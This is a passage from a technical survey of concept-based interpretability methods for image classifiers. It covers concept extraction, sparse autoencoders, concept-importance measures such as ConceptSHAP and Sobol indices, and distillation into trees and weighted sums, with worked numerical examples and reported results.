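CRAFT needs another step to show where a concept appears in an image, because pooling removes the locations. Most heatmap methods would need the gradient of the "window" strength with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the activations, but the strength comes from a search for the best fit, which can't be differentiated in the usual way. Fel, Picard and colleagues solve this with implicit differentiation. At the best fit, the strengths satisfy a known set of conditions. If the activations change slightly, the strengths must change so that they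 still satisfy those conditions, and this requirement determines the gradient of the strengths with respect to the activations.

In the example with activations (2, 2, 4), raising the glass activation by 0.1 raises the window strength by about 0.031 and lowers the wheel strength by about 0.006. Multiplying such gradients by those of the earlier layers identifies the pixels that triggered "window". Another method, which needs no gradients, is to cover part of the image, fit the strengths again and see which ones fall.

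In one CRAFT example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap showed only which areas mattered to the classification. CRAFT's maps marked the ground as "dirt" and the astronaut's legs as "ski pants", and both concepts are common in photographs of people shovelling.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. They divided participants' accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. For a network with a hidden bias that distinguished huskies from wolves, ACE scored 1.15 and the best ordinary heatmap method scored 1.34. CRAFT scored 1.38 with example crops alone and 1.53 when the maps were added. For two similar species of fox, however, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with it than with no explanation.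 The maps seem to help when the network relies on something a person can easily name.

### One problem with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that all of these methods solve versions of one problem, dictionary learning. The dictionary is the list of concept vectors, W, and the task is to write each row of activations as a weighted sum of its entries, with as little error as possible. The methods differ in the constraints they place on the dictionary and the weights. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) takes the same view.

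| Method | Constraint | Error on ResNet50 | Strengths equal to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means (ACE) | One concept per crop, always at strength 1 | 0.66 | 95% |
| PCA | Concept vectors at right angles, negative values allowed | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative values | 0.57 | 44% |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the strengths, and only a few may differ from zero | not compared | not compared |

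The constraints lead to different results on the three invented crops. K-means with two clusters groups the crop containing both objects with the window crop and represents both by their average, (1, 2, 4.5), so it loses the wheel in the mixed crop as a separate concept. PCA cannot return both "wheel" and "window", because the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) are not at right angles. Because PCA finds directions of variation, it can also miss a concept that is equally strong in every image, such as a dog's head in photographs of dogs. NMF recovers both "wheel" and "window" from these crops.

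The choice of method therefore partly determines which concepts appear. If NMF splits a car into parts, this is partly because it can only combine concepts by adding them, without subtracting any.

The errors in the table, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, are also large (a perfect reconstruction would score 0). Yet Zhang and colleagues found that networks kept most of their accuracy when running on a reconstruction from NMF. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but both results can hold if much of the variation in a layer has little effect on the predicted class. A reconstruction can then preserve the prediction while missing much of what the layer represents.

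### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT and ICE are usually used to find a few dozen concepts in one class, but a layer in superposition may represent thousands across all classes. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to find these larger sets of concepts. They train on one batch of activations at a time, so they can use millions of images.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, gives a typical design. For a list of activations x at one location, the autoencoder computes

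z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc turn the activations into a score for each candidate concept. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder adds up the vectors of the remaining concepts, weighted by their scores, to give x′. Training adjusts the weights and the constants b_enc and b_dec to bring x′ as close as possible to x. Bozoukov used k = 32 and 16 times as many concepts as channels, so a layer with 512 channels would have 8,192 concepts, of which at most 32 could be active at one location.

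Other designs replace TopK with a penalty. They minimise the reconstruction error plus λ times a measure of how active the concepts are (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026). A larger λ leaves fewer concepts active but makes the reconstruction worse. *SALVE* (2025) uses such a penalty on the 512 pooled activations of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet50.

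Bozoukov trained autoencoders on five middle layers of InceptionV1, using about a billion lists of activations for each layer. In one of the earlier layers, many concepts responded to animals in particular poses, such as facing left or right. In the later layers, many responded to particular species, including breeds of dog. This fits the pattern that Olah and colleagues found in the same network's dog-head detectors. But Bozoukov supports the finding with selected examples and does not report how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the layers. The training data came from the ten locations with the strongest activations in each image, which excludes most backgrounds.

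Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, give more complete numbers. They trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons to distinguish healthy cells from cells with three Parkinson's disease mutations. They then trained autoencoders on one of its late layers, which has 512 channels. With 4,096 concepts, they found:

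| Penalty λ | Active concepts per location | Variation left unexplained | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.5% to 89.9% |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

A linear classifier on the original network reached 90.3% accuracy. At the highest penalty, the autoencoder missed nearly three quarters of the variation in the layer but lost only about two points of accuracy, so accuracy is a weak test of whether a set of concepts describes a layer.

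Park and colleagues interpreted concepts from the autoencoders with the highest penalty, which describe the layer least completely. Their examples look convincing. The network's own channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, while the autoencoder's concepts picked out single structures, such as the envelope of the nucleus. But the 72% that these autoencoders miss may contain concepts that are just as important and harder to read.

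Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct most of the variation in a layer's activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that TopK autoencoders with 32 active concepts explain 96% of the variation on DINOv2, a vision transformer. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than two variants of NMF at the same level of sparsity, in tests on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and three transformers. Its detailed scores are for DINOv2, where a TopK autoencoder explained 90% of the variation and the NMF variants explained 67% and 55%. Much of the recent work on vision, including *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), studies transformers, so comparable figures for convolutional networks are scarce.

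A good reconstruction does not show that the autoencoder has found the right concepts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested this with collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They gave each method as many concepts as there were objects in the set and checked whether any single concept could indicate whether each object was present. On ResNet50, a TopK autoencoder averaged 82% accuracy and one of the NMF variants 83%. These results are weaker than they look because each collage contains only four objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% of the time with 20.

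Fel, Lubana and colleagues did much better with archetypal autoencoders, which must build each concept vector as a weighted average of activations from real images. These reached 96% on the same test. They also came closer to the directions that the network's final layer uses to recognise classes. With 1 for a perfect match, the standard autoencoder scored between 0.23 and 0.33 on ResNet50, depending on the size of its dictionary, and the archetypal ones scored about 0.6. (Whether they also give the same concepts on every training run is disputed, notably by Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*.)

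The collages are useful tests because the right answer is known. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* points out that more complex images lack such tests. Experiments with people are an alternative. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes one by Borowski and colleagues, who showed participants images that activated a channel strongly or weakly and asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. This measures whether people can predict a channel's response, even if they can't name what it responds to.

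Some researchers doubt that an autoencoder suits a network that has already been trained. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) argues that an autoencoder's two layers are too few to separate a convolutional network's activations accurately, and builds sparsity into the network itself instead. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes inserting extra layers, in which each channel represents one concept, and then adjusting them by training. The modified network performs about as well as the original, but its concepts may not be the same.

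### The choice of layer

Each of these methods describes a single layer, which the user usually has to choose. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose a fairly late one as a compromise, because earlier layers were better at grouping colours and textures and later layers were better at grouping objects. Zhang and colleagues preferred the last convolutional layer, partly because the rest of the network after it is linear and each concept has the same weight in every image.

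Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the quality of the concepts found after each of four blocks of ResNet50, and those from the last block were generally the best. But Fel, Picard and colleagues warn that distinct concepts merge towards the end of a network, as the network brings images of the same class together. A late layer may be easier to summarise because it has lost some of the detail. CRAFT therefore looks for sub-concepts in earlier layers when a concept is hard to understand.

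Discovery thus tends to work less well in the early layers, as labelling with Broden did. Even good concepts in every layer would not show how the network builds complex concepts from simple ones. Running CRAFT on two layers might give "curve" in one and "wheel" in the other, but each factorisation only reconstructs the activations of its own layer, so neither measures how much the network uses the curve to build the wheel.

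## How much does each concept contribute to the output?

A concept can account for much of a layer's activations without mattering to the network's answer. In an example from Fel, Boutin and colleagues, grass may be prominent in the activations for photographs of St Bernards even if the network could recognise the breed without it. The TCAV score only partly solves this problem, because it measures how many images have their logit raised by a concept, but not by how much. Other methods try to measure the size of the effect.

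### Splitting a class's weights

Many convolutional networks end in two steps. Average pooling replaces each channel's map with its average, which leaves one list of activations, ā, for the whole image. The network then computes the logit for "car" as w·ā + b, where w holds one weight per channel and b is a constant. The weights give each channel's exact influence on this logit, but the channels themselves are hard to interpret.

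Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which Zhou, Sun and colleagues published in 2018, rewrites w in terms of labelled concepts. It uses concept vectors q₁, q₂ and so on, learned beforehand from a large collection of labelled images, and looks for a weighted sum of them that comes close to w:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The residual r is the part of the car's weights that the chosen concepts cannot express. Taking the dot product of both sides with ā splits the logit into matching parts. The first concept contributes s₁(q₁·ā), and the residual contributes r·ā.

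In an invented example, a layer has channels for curves, dark surfaces and glass, and the car's weights are (0.7, 0.2, 0.7). The wheel vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the window vector is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Half the wheel vector plus half the window vector is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which leaves a residual of (0.3, −0.4, 0.3). For a photograph with average activations of (2, 2, 4), the logit is 4.6 before adding b. Wheels contribute 1.4 of this, windows 2.2 and the residual 1.0.

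Each contribution also has its own heatmap. Pooling takes an average over locations, so the wheel contribution is the average of a value computed at each location. Colouring each location by its value shows where the evidence for wheels was.

The residual is the part of the prediction that the concepts leave unexplained, and its share differs between images even though w stays the same. It makes up 22% of the logit in the photograph above, but 43% (1.2 out of 2.8) in another with activations of (3, 0, 1). A small residual in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small share of the logit in a given photograph. Adding concepts shrinks the residual but makes the explanation longer, and Zhou and colleagues want an explanation to be both faithful and simple.

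Overlap between concepts also makes their individual contributions less certain than their sum. When two concept vectors are as similar as Fong and Vedaldi's "dog" and "cat", shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the total much.

Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge explanations from their method and others. They report that the workers found their method's explanations more faithful and interpretable. The arithmetic above is better evidence of faithfulness, because people can judge whether an explanation is readable and plausible but cannot see what the network computes.

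### Splitting the activations

In ICE, Zhang and colleagues split the activations instead of the weights. The factorisation leaves a residual too, so the logit becomes

logit = Σ (average strength of concept i) × (pᵢ·w) + (average residual)·w + b

where pᵢ is the vector of concept i. The factor pᵢ·w is the concept's weight for the class and is the same for every image.

In the earlier example of factorisation, the wheel vector was (2, 1, 0), the window vector was (0, 1, 3), and activations of (2, 2, 4) gave strengths of about 0.94 and 1.31. With the car weights above, the two concepts have weights of 1.6 and 2.3. The same photograph now has two explanations (rounded, and leaving out b):

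| What the method splits | Wheel | Window | Residual | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car's weights, as in IBD | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| The activations, as in ICE | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 4.6 |

Both sums are exact, yet windows contribute over a third more in the second. An exact sum shows that nothing is missing, but it doesn't show that only one set of contributions is correct. Unlike the strengths, the contributions do not depend on the length chosen for each concept vector.

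*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves when such sums are exact. The result covers any method that rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, plus a constant if needed, provided the rest of the network is linear. One can then measure a concept's contribution by adding the concept alone to an empty image description, by removing it from the full one, or by multiplying its strength by the gradient, and all three give the same number. The contributions and the constant add up to the logit of the reconstructed activations, about 4.51 here, rather than the original 4.6.

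The maximum difference between these two logits depends on the reconstruction error and on how strongly the last layer can amplify it. Kůr and colleagues measured both on ResNet50, using half of 25,000 ImageNet images to find concepts and the other half for testing. The error in the logits was about a quarter of the theoretical maximum for pooled activations and about a tenth for unpooled ones. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that the last layer hardly amplifies, and errors at different locations partly cancelled when averaged. This helps explain why networks keep most of their accuracy even with rather poor reconstructions.

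### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the whole set of concepts. Ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still leave out most of what the network needs. Completeness measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available:

η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

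To find the accuracy from concepts, Yeh and colleagues multiply the activations at each location by every concept vector and set results below a threshold to zero. They then train a small network, g, to turn these concept scores back into activations, pass those through the rest of the original network, which is unchanged, and use the best accuracy that g can achieve. In their animal experiment, Inception-V3 was 90% accurate on 50 classes, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. If the concepts alone gave 79%, subtracting the 2% from both accuracies would make completeness 0.77/0.88, or 0.875.

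High completeness shows that the concept scores contain enough information to recover the labels, but not that the network uses the information in that way, because g learns from the labels how to combine the scores. Even random directions would preserve most of the information in the activations if there were enough of them. Two classifiers can also be equally accurate but wrong about different images. Kůr and colleagues therefore measure how well concepts recover the network's own outputs. In their tests, training a better final step reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the error came from the concepts themselves.

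To divide completeness among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from game theory and share out a joint result among the members of a group. Their version, ConceptSHAP, gives concept i the score

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where m is the number of concepts and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out concept i. This is the same as adding the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much completeness rises when concept i joins.

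Suppose completeness is 0.6 with wheels alone, 0.5 with windows alone and 0.8 with both. Wheels raise it by 0.6 if they are added first and 0.3 if they are added second, so their score is the average, 0.45. Windows raise it by 0.5 or 0.2, so their score is 0.35. The two scores sum to 0.8, the completeness with both concepts. Averaging over every order is the only rule that makes the scores sum to the total, treats interchangeable concepts alike, gives zero to concepts that never change completeness, and carries over to weighted sums of completeness scores.

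The scores can capture concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues describe an output that depends on whether an odd number of m concepts is present, where each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the others. Without information about every concept, one can only guess the output, so completeness is 0 for any m − 1 concepts and 1 for all m. If the concepts are added one at a time, only the last raises completeness. Each concept is last in 1/m of the possible orders, so each scores 1/m. This equal division is the only fair one, and a measure based on small changes to one concept could miss it. In the animal experiment, Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts, which have about nine quadrillion subsets, so one has to estimate the average from a sample.

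Yeh and colleagues also tested whether their method discovers the right concepts. They drew images with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the labels, and asked 20 people to name the shape that each discovered concept represented. People identified all five with their method, which searches for a complete set of concepts, but only 3.9 on average with PCA, 3.8 with clustering and 3.0 with ACE. This confirms that the method finds the relevant concepts, but it does not check the importance scores.

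An experiment on film reviews comes closer to checking them. A small convolutional network sorted the reviews into positive and negative, and four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. (By definition, the ConceptSHAP scores should also add up to 0.97, but the published ones add up to 0.90, which may be due to estimation error.) Yeh and colleagues then added five typical phrases from one concept to the end of every review. Phrases from a bluntly negative concept lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases from a milder one lowered it to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the blunt concept misses. If so, the ConceptSHAP score measures how much a concept adds to the others across all the reviews, which can differ from how much it can change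 a single prediction.

### Importance as a share of variance

CRAFT measures importance by disturbing the concepts. It multiplies the strength of each concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered strengths and runs the rest of the network to get an output, Y. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of each concept:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the one for i)] / Var(Y)

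The numerator is the variance of Y when only the multiplier of concept i varies, averaged over many settings of the other multipliers. The denominator is the variance of Y when all the multipliers vary at once. Fel, Picard and colleagues chose this measure over gradients partly because gradients in large networks are noisy, and become noisier the further the layer is from the output.

The index measures how much of the logit's variance involves a concept, not the concept's share of the logit. In the car photograph, ICE gave contributions of 1.50 for wheels and 3.00 for windows. Doubling a contribution quadruples its variance, so the indices are 0.2 and 0.8, although windows supply only about 65% of the logit. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 3 gets the same index as one that raises it by 3. Because each total index includes the concept's joint effects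 with others, the indices can sum to more than 1.

Fel, Picard and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with the TCAV ranking in two tests on ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet50. In the deletion test, they removed concepts from the reconstructed activations, the most important first, and recorded how quickly the logit fell. In the insertion test, they started with no concepts, added them in the same order, and recorded how quickly the logit rose. They ran both tests on 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, with five random seeds. The logit changed faster with the Sobol ranking in both tests, whether they found the concepts with NMF, PCA or two other factorisations.

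This is good evidence that Sobol indices are better than TCAV scores at ranking concepts by the effect of removing them. The result is expected, since removing a concept means setting its multiplier to zero, whereas two concepts with very different effects can both have a TCAV score of 1. The tests also check only the order of the concepts, so replacing the indices 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.51 and 0.49 would leave the curves unchanged.

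### Optimal measures and earlier layers

Fel, Boutin and colleagues pointed out that the methods behind heatmaps, which score pixels, can score concept strengths just as well. This gave them seven new measures of concept importance. For a network's last layer, they proved that four measures produce the best possible ranking in both the deletion and the insertion test:

- The strength of a concept multiplied by its gradient.
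- Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the strengths rise from zero to their actual values.
- Occlusion, which removes one concept at a time.
- RISE, which removes concepts at random and compares the outputs.

The proof depends on the logit being a sum of the concepts' contributions. The fastest way to lower a sum is to remove its largest term first, and all four measures rank the terms in that order. The Sobol index can rank them differently, because it is also high for a concept that strongly lowers the logit, and removing that concept early raises the logit. The four measures are also optimal in a third test, which removes random groups of concepts and checks whether the change in the output correlates with the importance of the removed concepts.

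Because these measures apply to single images, they can show that a network reaches the same answer in different ways, which a single importance score for the whole class would hide. For "lemon", Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. When a pile of round, yellow objects was the most important concept, the network was right only 40% of the time. The peel texture also led it to classify an orange as a lemon.

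In earlier layers, ReLU steps lie between the concepts and the logit, so the concepts' contributions no longer simply add up to the logit. Suppose the car logit is wheel + window − 2, or zero if that is negative, and both concepts have strength 2, which gives a logit of 2. Either concept alone gives 0, which suggests that neither contributes anything. Removing either one lowers the logit from 2 to 0, which suggests that each contributes 2, for a total of 4. Neither total equals the logit. The two measures differ because the first tests each concept alone and the second tests it with the other present.

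Kůr and colleagues saw similar disagreements when they rebuilt late activations of ResNet50 with a nonlinear method. With 50 concepts in the last block, contributions measured by removing concepts typically differed from the reconstructed logit by 4.2, compared with 3.5 for adding concepts alone and only 0.06 for strength times gradient. They also proved an upper limit on the total error, but it was hundreds of times larger than the actual errors. The nonlinearity came from the reconstruction, not the network, so the errors in a network's earlier layers could be larger or smaller.

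Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied eight importance measures after each of four blocks of ResNet50. On average, the measures became more faithful towards the end of the network in all three tests. One reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that in earlier layers ICE has to average a concept's weight over many images, and the average may not fit any particular image well. The importance scores are therefore least reliable in the earlier layers, where one would look for the features that make up a wheel.

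### Looking for relevance from the start

The methods above mostly find concepts first and score them afterwards. By contrast, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, search for the parts of a layer that matter most to a class. They usually start from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit backwards through the network and gives each activation a share of it. Dividing each share by its activation gives a list c, which describes how strongly the output responds to each channel. The relevance of a subspace is then

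R = (Uᵀa)·(Uᵀc)

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. The first factor is the part of the activations that lies in the subspace, and the second is the corresponding part of the response. PCA can pick directions that the network ignores. Relevance is high only where strong activations coincide with a strong response.

Chormai and colleagues use this formula in two methods. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the one subspace with the highest average relevance. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into several subspaces, each of which should be highly relevant to at least some images. For "basketball" in VGG16, DRSA separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The outfits match the jerseys that ACE found for the same class in a different network.

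The concepts' relevances add up to the total that LRP assigned to the layer, but so do those of any randomly chosen perpendicular subspaces that together cover the layer. For example, if two channels have activations of (3, 1) and a response of (0.2, 1), their relevances are 0.6 and 1.0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the relevances to 2.4 and −0.8. Both pairs sum to 1.6, so the sum cannot be used to judge which division is better.

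Chormai and colleagues compared divisions by covering patches of the image. Each subspace has its own heatmap, and they covered the most relevant patches of all the heatmaps in parallel while recording the class output. A lower score means that the output fell faster. With four concepts or subspaces per class, the scores included:

| Division of the layer | VGG16, ImageNet | ResNet18, scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
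| None | 5.97 | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Channels labelled by Network Dissection | 3.36 | not compared |
| Concept vectors from IBD | not compared | 2.57 |
| DRSA without the network's response | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.16 |

DRSA had the best score on both networks, but random subspaces achieved about 60% of its improvement on VGG16, so much of the gain seems to come from dividing the layer into subspaces, however they are chosen. The comparison with IBD is also uncertain, because it covers only seven kinds of scene and the error bars in that column reach 0.40, nearly as large as the difference between the two methods. On a newer network, NFNet-F0, leaving out the network's response did not change the score of 1.96.

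The test also favours concepts that occupy different parts of the image. Among the 50 ImageNet classes, "zebra" scored best, with separate evidence from the animal's shape, its stripes and its surroundings. Two concepts in the same place, such as the roundness of a wheel and the darkness of its tyre, would be unlikely to score well, however distinct they were inside the network.

### Contributions to a class and to a concept

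All of these methods measure contributions to a class. Wheels may contribute 1.50 to the car logit, but that number doesn't measure how much of the wheel's strength of 0.94 came from curves in an earlier layer. Two networks could have the same wheel contribution but build "wheel" from entirely different earlier concepts. One could use the same measures to find how much earlier concepts contribute to the wheel's strength. But a wheel usually takes several layers to form, with a ReLU step after most of them, so adding a curve and removing it could again give different answers.

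## What does distilling a network into a simpler model reveal?

Distillation usually trains a simpler model, such as a tree or a weighted sum, to give the same outputs as the network.

The usual measure of success is fidelity. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) defines fidelity as how accurately the simple model imitates the network, and distinguishes it from performance, which compares the simple model's answers with the true labels. Neither measures whether the two models reach their answers for the same reasons. Suppose a network's car logit is the wheel strength plus the window strength, and the two strengths are equal in every photograph. A copy that ignores wheels and doubles the window strength has perfect fidelity but gives the wrong explanation. Painting over the windows would expose the error, because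 the network's logit would halve and the copy's would drop to zero.

### A graph of parts

In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried to describe several layers at once. Their explanatory graph has one level for each chosen layer. Each node is a part pattern, such as a horse's ear, and each edge joins two patterns in adjacent levels that tend to be active together in a stable spatial arrangement.

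One channel often responds to several parts, such as a horse's head and its neck, so its activation map has several peaks. Some peaks are noise. To find the ones that represent parts, the method works down from the top layer and selects peaks that keep a steady position relative to patterns in the layer above.

Suppose the head pattern is typically at (100, 80) and the ear pattern at (110, 50), which is 10 pixels to the right and 30 pixels higher. If the head is at (140, 90) in a new photograph, the ear should be near (150, 60). The method scores activations by how close they are to the predicted position. Training adjusts the typical positions and selects the 15 patterns in the layer above that best predict each node's position. Four layers of VGG-16, with 20 or 40 patterns per channel, give about 61,000 nodes.

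The nodes are good part detectors. Zhang, Cao and colleagues measured how much the distance from a pattern to a bird's head, back and tail varied between images. On VGG-16, the variation was 0.064 of the image's diagonal for the graph's patterns and 0.140 for whole channels. This test favours the graph because it selects patterns for their stable positions. In a more independent test, the researchers used three labelled examples of an animal's head to find heads in new images. The average error over 30 kinds of animal was 0.125, compared with 0.184 for the best alternative.

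Kowal and colleagues object that the graph treats channels as detectors of object parts, which leaves out colours and textures and ignores superposition. The objection is partly unfair, because the graph allows one channel to have up to 40 meanings. But the graph separates those meanings by position, and each node belongs to a single channel, so it cannot represent a concept spread over several channels. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts are spread this way.

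Their other objection, that the edges have no meaningful weights, is stronger. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018), a later paper on the method, confirms that the graph models the relationship between nodes only by their displacement. An edge between "ear" and "head" therefore records where the ear should be, but not how much it adds to the head's activation. The method doesn't use the filter weights that connect the layers, so two patterns could share an edge even if neither affected the other. (The Visual Concept Connectome does measure the strength of its links.)

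### Decision modes

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) measures the size of contributions, but only contributions to a class.

The method first retrains the network's top convolutional layer and adds another one after it, with a penalty that pushes each channel to have a single peak when its part is present and to stay inactive otherwise. Each channel then tends to respond to one part, such as a bird's head, without part labels. The retrained network distinguishes one kind of animal from random images.

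Next, they write the network's score for each image as a weighted sum. The layers after the top convolutional layer contain only weighted sums and ReLU steps. For a given image, each ReLU either passes on its input or gives zero, so together these layers act as a single weighted sum:

y = g·x + b

Here x lists the strength of each channel, g is the gradient of the score y with respect to those strengths, and b is a constant. A channel's contribution is its strength multiplied by its entry in g. (The equation is approximate in practice, because the method reduces each channel's map to one number.)

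In the earlier example, the car logit was wheel + window − 2, or zero if that is negative. If both strengths are 2, then g = (1, 1) and b = −2, so wheels and windows contribute 2 each. If both strengths are 0.5, the logit is zero and g = (0, 0), so neither contributes anything. The weights in g therefore depend on the image.

The final step merges images with similar weights. Each image of the animal starts as a separate leaf of a tree. The algorithm repeatedly joins two groups and gives the new group a shared set of weights, called a decision mode. These weights follow the average direction of the images' gradients, with the less important channels set to zero. At each step, the algorithm chooses the merge that best balances keeping the number of modes small against separating the animal from other images. One mode might cover standing birds, which the network recognises by their heads,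 and another might cover flying birds, which it recognises by their wings. Once each channel is matched to a part, the channels' contributions can be added up for each part.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues call their method "gradient-based" and contrast it with distillation, because the tree summarises the network's gradients instead of learning to copy its outputs. They argue that it therefore reflects the network's predictions more directly. But people still read the tree, a simpler model, in place of the network. The tree also explains the modified network, and an ordinary VGG-16 might recognise the same animals differently. The penalty is also incompatible with the skip connections in ResNets.

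They tested the trees on 30 kinds of animal from the ILSVRC Animal-Part images. The modified VGG-16 was 96.7% accurate on average. The trees gave these results:

| Level of the tree | Average number of modes | Accuracy | Fitness of contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.23 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.36 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.65 |
| Leaves | one per image | 87.8% | 1.00 |

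Fitness compares each channel's estimated contribution with its true one by dividing the smaller by the larger. A perfect match scores 1, and an estimate with the wrong sign scores 0.

With about five modes per animal, the trees were almost as accurate as the network. Since each image had only two possible answers, the tree and the network must have agreed on at least 91% of images on average. But two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and the fitness of those modes was only 0.23, the worst of any level, even though their accuracy was the best. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that the more detailed modes classify less accurately because the method looks for what images of the animal have in common and ignores other images.

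The low fitness is partly deliberate, because the modes leave out minor channels. The "true" contributions are gradients multiplied by activations, so the leaves score 1.00 by construction. The other scores therefore measure agreement with the gradients rather than with the effect of removing a channel.

In a separate test on birds, Zhang, Yang and colleagues did remove the channels for each of four parts. Estimates of a part's contribution from the second-level modes were off by an average of 1.3% of the network's average score, although the modes' fitness on the same dataset was only 0.21. Errors in individual channels may partly cancel when added up by part. But the 1.3% error is impressive only if the parts' contributions are much larger than that.

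### Weighted sums

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, call it "quite problematic" to judge a feature's importance by its gradient. They accept this for a tree that describes groups of images, but not for explaining a single prediction. (Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of both papers.) They instead distil the network into a weighted sum of concepts:

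ŷ ≈ α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ + b

Here ŷ is the network's score, yᵢ is the strength of concept i, and αᵢyᵢ is that concept's contribution. A second network computes new weights αᵢ for each image and learns to make the sum match the score. Its training does not use the true labels, because the aim is to copy the first network's mistakes as well. The sum is easy to read, but the second network is a 152-layer ResNet, much deeper than the networks it explains.

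Because the weights can change freely from image to image, many different sets of weights produce the same score. In the earlier car photograph, the logit was 4.6, the wheel strength was 0.94 and the window strength was 1.31. A weight of 4.89 on wheels and zero on windows gives 4.6, and so does a weight of 3.51 on windows and zero on wheels. Chen and colleagues found that plain distillation tended to credit very few concepts and ignore most of the strongly active channels.

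To prevent this, they add a penalty that keeps the weights close to a rough estimate, which in their animal experiments comes from the network's gradients. The penalty shrinks during training, so the gradients guide the early stages and matching the score matters more later.

In the animal experiments, the concepts were channels that the researchers had trained to respond to single parts. They measured a part's true contribution by removing its channels and recording how far the score fell. They then rescaled the falls so that the parts added up to the full score. The results for VGG-16 are averages over six animals, while the contribution errors cover only dogs:

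| Measure | Plain distillation | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, VGG-16 (network: 95.4%) | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Difference from the network's score, VGG-16 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| Error in part contributions, dogs | 0.164 | 0.089 |

On VGG-16, plain distillation matched the network's scores slightly better than distillation with the penalty, but its errors in the contributions for dogs were nearly twice as large. For the eyes, the average error was about 40% of the average score without the penalty and 18% with it. On the three other networks tested, the penalty slightly improved the match to the scores. With differences this small, it would have been hard to tell from the scores alone which explanation was better.

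This is stronger evidence than the tree's fitness scores, because removing channels tests the network itself. However, the rescaling hides some interaction. If removing either the eyes or the nose alone lowered the score by the full amount, the rescaling would assign half of the effect to each.

Chen and colleagues also explained one facial attribute in terms of 39 others. For "attractive", the weighted sum of the others was 74.9% accurate and the network 81.5%, so the other attributes did not capture everything the network used. The experiment measures how much some concepts contribute to another, but all the attributes are outputs of the same network, so it doesn't show how concepts in an early layer form a concept in a later layer.

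### Structural concept graphs

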